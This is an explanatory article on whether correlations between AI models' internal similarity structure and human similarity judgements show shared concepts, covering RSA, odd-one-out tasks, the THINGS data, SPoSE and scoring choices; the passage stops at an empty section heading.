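# Whether correlation between model representations and human judgements shows shared concepts

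## What is being compared, and why a correlation might matter

People judge a dog and a cat to be more alike than a dog and a van. A computer-vision model turns a photograph of each into a long list of numbers, and in a well-trained model the dog's numbers are usually closer to the cat's than to the van's. When they are, the person and the model rank the pairs in the same order. Researchers make the same comparison with hundreds or thousands of items and summarise the agreement across all the pairs as a single number, a correlation. Such agreement is called representational alignment, and cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study it. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) complain that the three fields keep rediscovering one another's methods under new names.

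It is less settled what a high correlation shows. On one reading, the model has something like our concept of a dog. A concept is what lets a thinker sort things into a kind, recognise new cases and make inferences about them, so this is a strong conclusion to draw from a table of distances. How strong it is depends on what goes into the table.

### Representations and distances

A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI models, consists of many simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation, and passes it on. A photograph enters the network as pixel values, and a sentence enters as numbers that stand for its words. The last layer produces the output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The activations of all the units in an intermediate layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector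 (an ordered list of numbers). This vector is the model's representation of the item at that layer. The same photograph has a different vector at each layer, so one has to specify the layer.

Two numbers can give the position of a point on a sheet of graph paper, and three can give the position of a point in a room. Several thousand numbers give a point in a space that nobody can draw, but distance is calculated the same way. The straight-line distance between two points is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Suppose a layer has only two units, and the dog's vector is (1, 2), the cat's is (1, 3) and the van's is (4, 6). Dog and cat differ by 0 on the first unit and 1 on the second, so they are 1 apart. Dog and van differ by 3 and 4, so they are 5 apart. Cat and van differ by 3 on both units, so they are about 4.2 apart.

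A dissimilarity matrix is a table that gives this distance for every pair of items, and the overall pattern of distances is the system's representational geometry. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) applies the same idea to brains, with neurons in place of units, and describes the matrix as a record of which distinctions a population of neurons preserves and which it discards. One of its examples is a brain-scanning study of pictures of animals and vehicles, in which people's similarity judgements and activity in part of the visual cortex both reflected the division into categories.

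Researchers have long disputed whether human similarity judgements behave like distances. A distance is the same in both directions, but the psychologist Amos Tversky found in 1977 that people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Judgements also shift with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites both Tversky's rejection of geometric theories and a reply by Robert Nosofsky, who showed in 1986 that distances can fit human judgements very well if the dimensions are stretched or shrunk to suit each context. So if a model's fixed distances track human judgements, that is an empirical finding, and it applies to the context in which people made those judgements.

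### Comparing relations instead of units

Researchers compare distances rather than individual parts because nobody knows which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other. Unit 412 of a vision model, for example, has no obvious counterpart in a person. A person who sorts pictures supplies only choices, and a brain scanner supplies readings from voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) compares artificial networks with human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and human similarity judgements, and the measured units do not correspond to the network's units in any of these cases. Two networks of identical design have a milder version of the problem, because training from different random starting points can produce different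 representations.

Comparing distances avoids this problem. Shuffling the order of a layer's units changes every vector but leaves the distances between them the same. The model's distance between dog and cat and the dissimilarity people report both describe the same pair, so researchers can compare them without first deciding what any single unit stands for. Researchers can also fit an explicit mapping from the units of one system to those of the other, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that this generally requires separate data.

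The idea goes back to Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who in 1970 called it second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a correspondence that preserves structure, and in a second-order isomorphism the relations among representations correspond to the relations among the things represented. Shepard and Chipman argued that whatever the internal representation of a square is like, it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They thought it a mistake to look instead for a first-order isomorphism, between a thing and its own representation, as if the state of mind that represents a square were itself square.

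Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, turned the idea into a standard procedure for neuroscience. One computes a dissimilarity matrix for each system over the same items, then correlates the two matrices pair by pair. The procedure, usually called RSA, is now widely used, and *The topology of representational geometry* reports more than 3,300 citations of the 2008 paper. In one early application, researchers showed the same pictures of common objects to monkeys and to people. They recorded from the monkeys with electrodes and from the people with a scanner, so they could not compare the data neuron by neuron, but they found similar geometries in the corresponding region of the two species' brains.

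### What a correlation coefficient measures

Given two matrices over the same items, each pair of items has two numbers, one from the people and one from the model. A correlation coefficient summarises how strongly large values of one go with large values of the other. It runs from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no tendency either way) to −1 (perfect reversal).

The two coefficients in common use, Pearson's and Spearman's, reach 1 under different conditions. Pearson's reaches 1 only when the paired values fall exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's coefficient computed on the ranks of the values, so it reaches 1 whenever people and the model put the item pairs in the same order. If people rate five pairs of items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for dissimilarity, and the model's distances for the same pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the order is identical and Spearman's coefficient is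 1. Pearson's is 0.8, because the last point lies far off the line through the other four. If the model's distances were 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 instead, the last two pairs would swap places and Spearman's coefficient would drop to 0.9.

The choice between Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients depends on how much meaning one gives to the sizes of the distances, rather than just their order. There is seldom reason to expect questionnaire ratings to rise in strict proportion to distances between activation vectors, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that researchers often use Spearman's coefficient for that reason. Neither coefficient depends on the overall scale of measurement. A tutorial, *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, likens this to comparing the urban layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, where a difference in size need not mean a difference in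 layout.

Correlation is often also used one step earlier, to measure the distance between items. The correlation distance between two items is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between their vectors, taken across units. It ignores how strongly the layer responds overall and depends only on the pattern of the response. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a Euclidean distance of about 3.7, but their correlation distance is zero. Mehta and Bonner use correlation distances to fill each matrix, then Spearman's coefficient to compare the matrices. Their behavioural data cover 1,854 kinds of object; they use one part of these to pick the best-matching layer of each network and compute the score on the other part. Even 500 objects make 124,750 pairs, and a single coefficient for all of them doesn't show which pairs agree. There is also no agreed threshold for a "high" coefficient. Textbook scales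 set it at different values, and the best attainable value depends on how consistent the human judgements are.

### Why researchers want the comparison

Psychologists and neuroscientists want models of the mind, and if a network organises pictures as people do, how it came to do so is at least a candidate explanation of how people did. Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of networks to sort images into anywhere from 2 to 64 classes, and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000. Their human data came from about 4.7 million trials in which some 12,000 participants saw three images and picked the odd one out. Networks that learned as few as eight broad classes matched the human similarities better than the 1,000-class networks did. Coarsely trained networks also surpassed every other model they tested, including much larger ones such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with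 text. Mehta and Bonner conclude that vision may need much simpler learning signals than researchers had assumed. The experiment shows that a coarse signal can be enough for a network, but the correlation is only indirect evidence about whether children learn from such a signal.

Other researchers want to understand the AI systems themselves. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, argue that alignment between two agents affects how well they communicate, follow each other's decisions and predict each other's actions. As one illustration, they cite work by Raja Marjieh and colleagues, who gave GPT language models pairs of colours, written as six-character web colour codes, and asked them to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Marjieh and colleagues then correlated the ratings with people's, and did the same for musical pitch,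 loudness, timbre, consonants and taste. They took the similarities from the model's written answers, as they would with a person, and did not examine the inside of the network.

Safety is another reason to ask whether models share our concepts. Someone who tells an AI system to avoid dangerous or unfair actions is relying on it to sort actions into dangerous and safe, fair and unfair, roughly as people do. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives cases where a system had the right word but sorted things wrongly. An image classifier had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind wolves in photographs. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the paper attributes to the system having no notion that people cross there. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) argues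 that what a person values, and even what they are able to value, depends on the concepts they use. If that is right, we cannot check whether a model shares our values without some check on whether it shares our concepts, and a correlation with human judgements looks like an easy way to begin.

### Three claims that often run together

A high correlation can encourage any of the following conclusions.

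1. From the model, one can predict what people will choose.
2. Over the tested items, the model's representational geometry matches the geometry of people's judgements.
3. The model and the people share the concepts under which they sort those items.

These are the prediction claim, the geometry claim and the concept claim, and they call for different evidence.

Testing the prediction claim requires new human choices and a count of how many the model predicts correctly, regardless of how it does so. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which sort a list by quite different procedures but return the same result. Two systems can likewise make the same choices from very different internal representations, if they also differ in how they turn representations into choices.

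Testing the geometry claim requires the distances themselves, and the claim applies only to the items, model layer and distance measure tested. A match on photographs of animals and vehicles gives no information about tools, let alone about an abstract concept such as justice.

Having a concept includes being able to recognise new cases and draw inferences, so a claim about shared concepts extends beyond the tested items. A matrix over a fixed set of items captures neither ability. The networks with eight classes, for example, had a geometry closer to people's than the networks with 1,000 classes did, although their training did not reward them for telling most kinds of object apart.

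A recent study of moral categories found that a language model's answers and its internal similarities can move closer to human judgements largely independently. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, took 251,334 crowd-sourced judgements of everyday actions and coded each action by how typical it was of ten categories, including care, harm, fairness and cheating. They then trained four language models on these judgements in two ways. The first was direct preference optimisation, a standard method that teaches a model to prefer one written answer to another. After this training, the models' moral answers matched the human ones about 69 to 78 per cent of the time, but the correlation between the models' internal similarities and the human ones barely changed, at roughly 0.05. The second method adjusted the internal similarities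 directly. It raised that correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28, but the answers improved only slightly, and in one model hardly at all.

The absolute values are hard to interpret because each judgement came from a single annotator and the correlation is averaged over all layers. The contrast between the two methods is more reliable, because both used the same judgements and models. Learning to give the answers people give did not also produce the human geometry.

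Published summaries do not always keep the claims separate. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes a study of odd-one-out judgements by people and by two AI models, together with several comparisons of other kinds, as evidence of one "shared geometry". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further. It reports that language models separate moral categories along axes derived from short written scenarios, much as human labels do, and concludes that the models encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment". (The same study also altered the representations while the models ran and measured how their moral judgements changed, which is evidence of another sort.)

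By comparison, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that models represent the moral foundations in distinct directions, but finds no evidence of the structure that moral psychology predicts among them. Li and colleagues looked at 23 models and found that most failed to separate typical cases of care from typical cases of harm, while all 23 separated sanctity from degradation. These results need not contradict one another, because each team measured a different aspect of the geometry, but no single result justifies the word "isomorphic".

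Rane and colleagues want models to have human concepts, but they treat a match between representations as a clue, not a guarantee that a model uses those concepts as people do. Some philosophers would reply that similarity of meaning can be nothing more than similarity of geometry over a rich enough range of items. On their view, the geometry claim and the concept claim would become the same claim once the range was rich enough.

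## How people's choices are collected and turned into similarities

People can't list the distances between everything they know about, so researchers build the human similarity data from answers to many small questions. The form of the question introduces its own bias, and it limits how many items a study can cover because the number of possible questions rises steeply with the number of items.

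### Five tasks

| Task | What one trial yields | Possible trials with n items | With 1,854 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rating | A number for one pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 1.72 million |
| Arrangement on a screen | Distances between all the items shown | 1, if they all fit | 1, in principle |
| Odd-one-out | The most similar of three pairs | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 1.06 billion |
| Anchor | Which of two items is closer to a third | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 | 3.18 billion |
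| Pair of pairs | The more similar of two pairs | P(P − 1)/2, where P = n(n − 1)/2 | 1.48 trillion |

A numerical rating fills one cell of the similarity matrix directly. But one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3, and a person's use of the scale may change during the task. A seven-point scale also cannot record differences smaller than one point, and *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) gives this coarseness as one reason to avoid ratings altogether.

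In an arrangement task, people drag pictures around a screen until similar ones lie close together. One arrangement of 92 pictures would give all 4,186 distances, so this method is by far the quickest. The flat screen biases the results because at most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another. A person who finds four items equally unlike each other therefore cannot show this. Researchers reduce the bias by having people arrange several different subsets.

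Picking the odd one out of three items means choosing the most similar of the three pairs, and it leaves the order of the other two pairs unknown. With a small set, researchers can cover every triplet. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* used 45 items, which make 14,190 triplets, and split them into 43 groups of 330 to give each participant a manageable share. The task has no rating scale for participants to misuse, but their choice depends on the third item, and broad categories tend to dominate it. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* that people will almost always group two objects from one category when the third comes from another. A random triplet therefore rarely shows how similar objects, such as a fork and a spoon, differ.

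In the anchor task, one of three items is the reference, and people choose which of the other two is more similar to it. Any of the three could be the reference, so each set of three gives three possible trials instead of one. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used this task with 600 pictures of materials. In 2021, Brett Roads and Bradley Love introduced a version that collects more comparisons per trial. They put one picture in the middle of eight others and asked for the two most similar to it. Both chosen pictures are then counted as more similar to the middle one than each of the six left over, so a single trial gives twelve anchor comparisons. However, people may judge the similarity of two items differently depending on which one is the reference.

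In the most general of these comparisons, participants choose which of two pairs is more similar. The anchor task is the special case in which the two pairs share an item. When the pairs share no item, participants must decide, for example, whether a fork and a spoon are more alike than a horse and a zebra, with no common standard for judging both pairs.

### From choices to a similarity matrix

Researchers use odd-one-out choices to calculate a similarity for each pair of items. A pair's similarity is the share of trials containing both items in which people rejected the third item.

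Suppose a set contains only a dog, a cat, a wolf, a van and a spoon. People keep the dog and the cat together in 40 per cent of trials when the third item is the wolf, 90 per cent when it is the van and 95 per cent when it is the spoon. The similarity of dog and cat is the average of these three figures, 0.75.

This number depends on the other items in the set as well as on the pair. If a fox and a hyena replaced the van and the spoon, the similarity of dog and cat would fall, even if people's views of dogs and cats stayed the same. The average over all pairs in a complete set is always one third, whatever people think, because they keep exactly one pair out of three in every trial. A value of 0.75 therefore means that a pair is much more alike than most pairs in this set, and one cannot compare it with a value from a different set of items.

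Zheng and colleagues collected two or three answers to each of the 17,296 possible triplets of 48 objects. With larger sets, researchers have answers for only a sample of triplets, and for some pairs, the share of trials in which people kept the pair together rests on a handful of trials. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, therefore estimate this share as (c + 1)/(m + 2) instead of c/m, where m is the number of trials that included the pair and c is the number in which people kept it together. A pair that people kept together in all eight of its trials gets 0.9 instead of 1. They treat a pair that nobody saw as missing.

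### Similarity in context

Averaging over the third item treats its influence as noise. Tversky's 1977 objections suggest that this influence may be central to similarity. In one of his examples, people had to say which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, they most often chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they most often chose Hungary, because the new list made a different grouping of the countries stand out.

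How similar people judge two objects to be also depends on the third item. In a hypothetical example from Zheng and colleagues, a tomato and milk go together as food if the third item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, participants judged chrome similar to moonstone when the third item was paper, but dissimilar when it was tin. Averaging over all third items gives an intermediate value that may not match any of these judgements.

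Tversky's other objection was the asymmetry he found between North Korea and China, which odd-one-out data cannot show. When people keep the two countries together in a trial, their choice does not record which country is being compared to which, and the resulting matrix has a single cell for the pair. The matrix's symmetry is therefore not evidence that human similarity is symmetric. An anchor task can reveal the asymmetry because either country can serve as the reference.

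One response is to put the context into the model. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* starts from the trials of Roads and Love. Its authors took the two pictures that a participant had chosen, added one that the participant had passed over, and treated the last as the odd one out. Each original trial gave six such triplets, with the central picture as their context. The model first computes a vector for every picture. It then uses the context picture's vector to produce a matrix A, and calculates the similarity of pictures i and j as

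s(i, j | context) = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two vectors after a transformation that is the same in every context. Changing the context changes A, which stretches some directions of the space and shrinks others, much as Nosofsky had proposed. In one triplet, a canoe, a dog and a horse-drawn cart, the model without context rejected the dog and grouped the two vehicles. When the context was a deer, the context-sensitive model rejected the canoe, as the participant had.

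Across six vision models, adding context raised accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points over the same model fitted without it. In one typical case, accuracy rose from 59.5 to 68.5 per cent, where guessing would give 33.3. The gain is real but hard to interpret because of how the triplets were made. Participants compared each picture with the central one, not the three pictures with one another, so a model without access to the central picture lacks information that their choices depended on. The conversion to triplets also assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the two chosen pictures are more like each other than like the rest, which participants were never asked to judge. Such data are almost certain to show a large benefit from context, and the size of that benefit is a poor guide to how much context matters in an ordinary odd-one-out task.

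### The THINGS choices and SPoSE

The human judgements that Mehta and Bonner used come from the largest of these efforts. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) used one unlabelled photograph for each of 1,854 kinds of nameable thing, such as aardvarks and zucchini. The participants were workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were told to focus on the object but were given no criterion for oddness. They earned ten cents for twenty trials, and half of their responses took less than about 2.8 seconds.

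Hebart and colleagues collected about 5.5 million choices and discarded 15 per cent, which came from workers who answered too fast, too repetitively or with contradictory personal details. That left 4,699,160 choices by 12,340 people, covering less than half of one per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Each pair of objects appeared about eight times on average, always as the same two photographs. People may have matched two objects because both photographs were very red, so the choices can reflect the photographs as well as the objects.

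Eight trials are too few to fix a pair's similarity with any precision. Zheng and colleagues therefore devised a method that pools information across pairs, called sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE. It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and each position in the list is a dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists: multiply the two numbers on each dimension and add up the results. The probability that people keep i and j together and reject k is then

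P(i, j together) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)].

In an example with two dimensions, one high for animals and the other high for vehicles, the dog is (2, 0), the cat is (1.5, 0) and the van is (0, 2). The dog and cat have a similarity of 3, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0. The formula gives a probability of about 0.91 that people will reject the van.

The program learns the dimensions from people's choices. It starts with 90 columns of random numbers and adjusts them to make those choices as probable as possible. A penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers drives most of them towards zero, and dimensions with only tiny values are dropped. Different starting numbers lead to slightly different results, so Hebart and colleagues ran the procedure 72 times and kept the most reproducible run, which had 66 dimensions. One of them then looked at the objects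 that scored highest on each dimension and gave it a name, such as "colorful" or "animal-related".

Pooling works well, judging by a test that Zheng and colleagues ran on the earlier, smaller dataset. They removed every triplet that contained any two of 48 chosen objects, fitted SPoSE to the rest, and predicted the similarities among the 48. The predictions correlated at 0.90 with the similarities from the complete set of triplets. SPoSE could therefore estimate how similar two objects were, such as a tuba and a bench, from triplets that compared each with other objects.

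### Thirty-five dimensions or sixty-six

The 66 dimensions may not be the features people use to think about objects, though some papers treat them that way. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) treats the constraints in SPoSE as ensuring that its dimensions are interpretable as "the latent structure of human cognition". *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses the published embedding as a "ground-truth human semantic space" for testing language models.

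Mahner and colleagues, who include two of the original developers of SPoSE, analysed the same 4.7 million choices with a different method. They first turned the choices into a matrix S of shares. They then looked for a table W of non-negative numbers whose rows have dot products that reproduce S as closely as possible. W has one row per object and one column per dimension. To choose the number of columns, they hid part of S, fitted W to the rest and checked how well it predicted the hidden part. This procedure selected 35 dimensions.

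The new embedding predicted 63.97 per cent of held-out choices with little more than half as many dimensions as SPoSE, which predicted 64.12 per cent. Even the most popular answer to a triplet accounts for only about 68 per cent of people's choices. The new embedding's similarities for the 48 test objects correlated at 0.90 with the human ones, as did SPoSE's.

Such different descriptions can predict equally well partly because of the penalty. Two identical columns x contribute 2xxᵀ to the similarities, the same as a single column √2·x, but the single column adds only about 71 per cent as much to the penalty. SPoSE therefore merges dimensions that are close to identical, and how close they must be depends on the strength of the penalty. Also, most dimensions contribute little to the predictions for any given object. *VICE* (2022), which proposes an alternative method, reports that between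 6 and 11 dominant dimensions per object account for most of SPoSE's predictive performance. More fundamentally, dot products do not change when all the axes are rotated together, so the similarities alone would fit infinitely many sets of axes. Requiring the numbers to be sparse and non-negative narrows these down.

The first version of SPoSE, built from about 1.45 million choices, had 49 dimensions. When Zheng and colleagues reran it from other starting points, only about 39 of them on average had a close match in another run. Some of the dimensions that appeared with more data were parts of old ones. For instance, a dimension that had mixed plants with the colour green split into two.

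This doesn't show that 35 is the true number of dimensions. Mahner and colleagues warn that too few dimensions can merge distinct properties, while extra ones can model noise and still look meaningful to someone reading the list of objects. The larger SPoSE embedding predicted similarities within categories, such as animals or vehicles, better than the 49-dimensional one in seven of eight datasets, though it was also based on more data.

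If 35 dimensions and 66 predict people's choices about equally well, the choices do not show that either list is the one set of human concepts. Using SPoSE as a reference for distances is still fairly safe, since both embeddings give much the same distances where anyone has checked. It is much less safe to conclude that a model shares a human concept because one of its units matches dimension 23, since an equally good description of the same people might not include that dimension.

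In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, 21 untrained participants rated videos of actions along 28 SPoSE dimensions, each illustrated by examples. Similarities calculated from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the model's. This is decent evidence that the dimensions mean something to people. However, people can make sense of many groupings when they see examples, so choosing between a longer and a shorter list of dimensions would require testing both with participants.

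### Choosing between pairs: Aligned Machine

*Aligned Machine* applies the pair-of-pairs task to embedding models, which turn words or pictures into vectors for search engines and recommendations. Li, Groos and Bent took words from an existing similarity test, discarded its expert scores, and paired the words at random. They also found a picture for each word, so a pair could be two words, two pictures or one of each. They recruited 115 adults through social media, and each made 25 choices in one session. The resulting 2,875 choices cover 872 distinct comparisons.

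Li, Groos and Bent then tested 12 models. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them and equals 1 when they point the same way. A model agreed with a person if the pair the person chose had the higher cosine similarity. Guessing would give an agreement of 0.50.

The seven text-only models scored between 0.57 and 0.69, and the five models that handle both text and pictures scored between 0.52 and 0.57 overall. These ranges are not directly comparable, because the text-only models were tested only on pairs of words, while the others' scores average over all three kinds of pair. The mixed models did best on pairs of pictures (about 0.59 to 0.64), worse on a picture with a word (0.52 to 0.56) and worst on pairs of words, where some fell below 0.50. The text-only models therefore still did better on pairs of words, the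 one kind that both groups saw. With only 100 word comparisons, though, a score slightly below 0.50 is indistinguishable from guessing.

When exactly two people answered the same comparison, they made the same choice in 85 of 161 cases, barely more than the half expected by chance. Nearly all of these cases must have involved a picture paired with a word, since comparisons using only words or only pictures had about nine or ten answers each, so the figure has little bearing on the text models' scores. The random pairing probably contributed to the disagreement. Two words drawn at random usually have little to do with each other, so a participant choosing between two such pairs is often deciding which is less unrelated. Some of these comparisons may have no settled human ordering for a model to match.

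## How a model's internal similarities are read out and scored against the choices

A network that processes photographs of a dog, a cat and a van produces activations, which researchers must convert into something they can compare with a person's choice of the odd one out. They pick a layer, reduce its activations to one vector per item, calculate how similar the vectors are and score the similarities against the human data. Decisions at each step can change the score.

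### From activations to one vector per item

With image classifiers, researchers usually look near the output. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared dozens of vision models with the first 1.46 million odd-one-out choices in the THINGS data, and found that early layers matched people's choices worse than late ones. Which late layer matched best depended on the training objective. In networks trained for classification in the standard way, the output layer, which holds one number per label, did better than the layer before it. With other objectives, the layer before it often did better.

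Language models differ in how their agreement with people changes from layer to layer. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested each layer of 32 language models on an anchor task with words. Agreement rises almost steadily through the first two thirds of the network in OpenELM-1.1B, but has two separate peaks in Gemma2-2B.

An item can still have several vectors within a single layer. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute one vector per token at each layer. A rare word may take up three or four tokens. Linhardt and colleagues use the vector of the word's last token. In models of this kind, a token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole word. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, average the vectors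 of all the word's tokens instead.

Many vision models also produce several vectors per input, because they divide an image into small square patches and compute a vector for each. To get one vector per image, researchers either average the patch vectors or use an extra summary vector that the network computes alongside them. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, averaged for one family of image classifiers and used the summary vector for another.

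The text around a word also affects how strong the correlation is and which layer gives the highest one. Schiekiera and colleagues entered 5,000 nouns into eight language models in several ways, and correlated the internal similarities with similarities derived from each model's own choices between words. When the noun appeared in a short question about its meaning or in the instructions for a task, the correlation averaged 0.43 to 0.46 and peaked about 30 per cent of the way through the network. When they averaged the noun's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, the correlation fell to 0.35 and peaked about 72 per cent of the way through.

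### Measuring the similarity of two vectors

Two common measures of similarity are the dot product, x · y, and cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of x's squared numbers. The choice between these measures can decide which item is the odd one out. Take the earlier layer with two units again, where the dog is (1, 2), the cat is (1, 3) and the van is (4, 6).

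| Measure | Dog–cat | Dog–van | Cat–van | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance (smaller = more alike) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | Van |
| Dot product | 7 | 16 | 22 | Dog |
| Cosine similarity | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.965 | Cat |
| Cosine similarity after centring | 0.90 | −0.99 | −0.96 | Van |

The van's vector is much longer than the others, so its dot products with them are large. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length and compares only directions. But all three vectors point roughly the same way, so a difference of only 0.002 in cosine determines the result. Centring means subtracting the average vector of all the items, here (2, 3.67), from each one before taking the cosine. This removes what the items have in common, so the result depends on how they differ.

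Language models need centring because their vectors tend to cluster in a narrow cone, as Schiekiera and colleagues explain. Without it, cosine similarities may reflect the direction that all the words share more than anything about a particular pair. Linhardt and colleagues found that centring improved scores slightly for most models. For vision models, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that cosine similarity nearly always did as well as the dot product or better. These are good reasons to use centred cosines, but researchers made these choices after seeing which measure agreed better with people.

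### Three scores

RSA uses the whole similarity matrix. For P pairs of items without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [P(P² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a pair's rank in the human data and its rank in the model. Using dissimilarities for both systems instead reverses both rankings and leaves ρ unchanged.

Choice accuracy uses single trials. For each triplet, the model's closest pair stays together and the remaining item counts as its odd one out. Over N trials,

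choice accuracy = (number of trials in which the model and the person reject the same item) / N.

Guessing matches the human choice one third of the time when there are three items to choose from, and half the time in an anchor task, where the model's choice is whichever of two items lies closer to the reference.

The third score also takes account of how clear the model's preference is. It uses SPoSE's formula for the probability of a choice, known as the softmax function, but first divides each similarity by a temperature T:

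P(i, j together) = exp(sᵢⱼ/T) / [exp(sᵢⱼ/T) + exp(sᵢₖ/T) + exp(sⱼₖ/T)].

A model scores well if it assigns high probabilities to the choices that people made.

Suppose that people and a model have the following similarities for a dog, a cat, a van and a bus.

| Pair | Human similarity | Model similarity | Human rank | Model rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
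| Van–bus | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog–van | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog–bus | 0.15 | 0.35 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat–van | 0.10 | 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cat–bus | 0.05 | 0.20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. (Pearson's coefficient for the same numbers is 0.96.) Yet people and the model reject the same item from all four sets of three: the van from dog, cat and van; the bus from dog, cat and bus; the dog from dog, van and bus; and the cat from cat, van and bus.

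Choice accuracy doesn't reflect either of the disagreements that lower ρ. The model ranks van–bus above dog–cat, but these pairs involve four different items, so no triplet contains both. It also ranks dog–bus above dog–van. The triplet of dog, van and bus contains both pairs, but the model ranks van–bus highest there, so the order of the other two doesn't affect its choice. A model that could only tell animals from vehicles would also get all four choices right.

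A model can also score well on RSA but poorly on choice accuracy. If a set contains many similar animals, the model may put the pairs in almost the right order and still fail on triplets such as dog, wolf and fox, where small differences decide which item people reject. Choice accuracy depends heavily on which triplets people saw, while RSA gives equal weight to every pair, including the many pairs of items that have almost nothing in common.

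For dog, cat and van at T = 0.2, the exponentials are exp(3.5) = 33.1 for dog–cat, exp(1.5) = 4.5 for dog–van and exp(1.25) = 3.5 for cat–van. The probability that the model rejects the van is 33.1/41.1 = 0.81. It would be 0.43 at T = 1 and above 0.999 at T = 0.05. Temperature never changes which item the model is most likely to reject, so it does not affect choice accuracy, but it does affect any score based on probabilities. The right temperature depends on the similarity measure. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so at T = 1 a model that uses them can never give any choice a probability above 0.79.

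Muttenthaler and colleagues set the temperature by calibration. They sorted triplets into ten groups by how confident the model was, then looked for the temperature that brought the average confidence in each group closest to the share of correct predictions. A well-calibrated model that gives its choices a probability of 0.6 is right about 60 per cent of the time.

Calibration still does not show whether the triplets that divide people are also close calls for the model. Linhardt and colleagues used the ratio of the two words' distances to the anchor to measure how clearly each model favoured one word, and correlated this with how much the human raters agreed. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was no higher for larger models. A model can therefore match the majority choice on most triplets without reflecting how divided people were. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across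 Abstraction Levels* (2024) raises the same concern, noting that fitting a model to the choices alone ignores people's uncertainty among the three options.

Averaging the similarities before scoring them can also change the result. Sanders and colleagues compared several AI models with human similarity ratings of 360 photographs of rocks, twelve from each of 30 geological types. Most models correlated strongly with people when the similarities were averaged within each pair of types. The correlations were modest over individual pairs of photographs, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

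Sanders and colleagues also argue that a low correlation may understate the agreement, because a person and a model may both judge rocks by lightness and grain size but weight them differently, which makes their matrices differ. To check for this, they turned each matrix into a map with eight dimensions, rotated and stretched the model's map to fit the human one, and compared the two one dimension at a time. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, lightness correlated at 0.93 but red-green hue at only 0.32. When they gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions, hue rose to 0.80. The smaller map had not kept the existing hue information separate. However, a map with more dimensions also has more freedom to fit the human one, which may explain some of the rise.

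### Choosing the layer on other items

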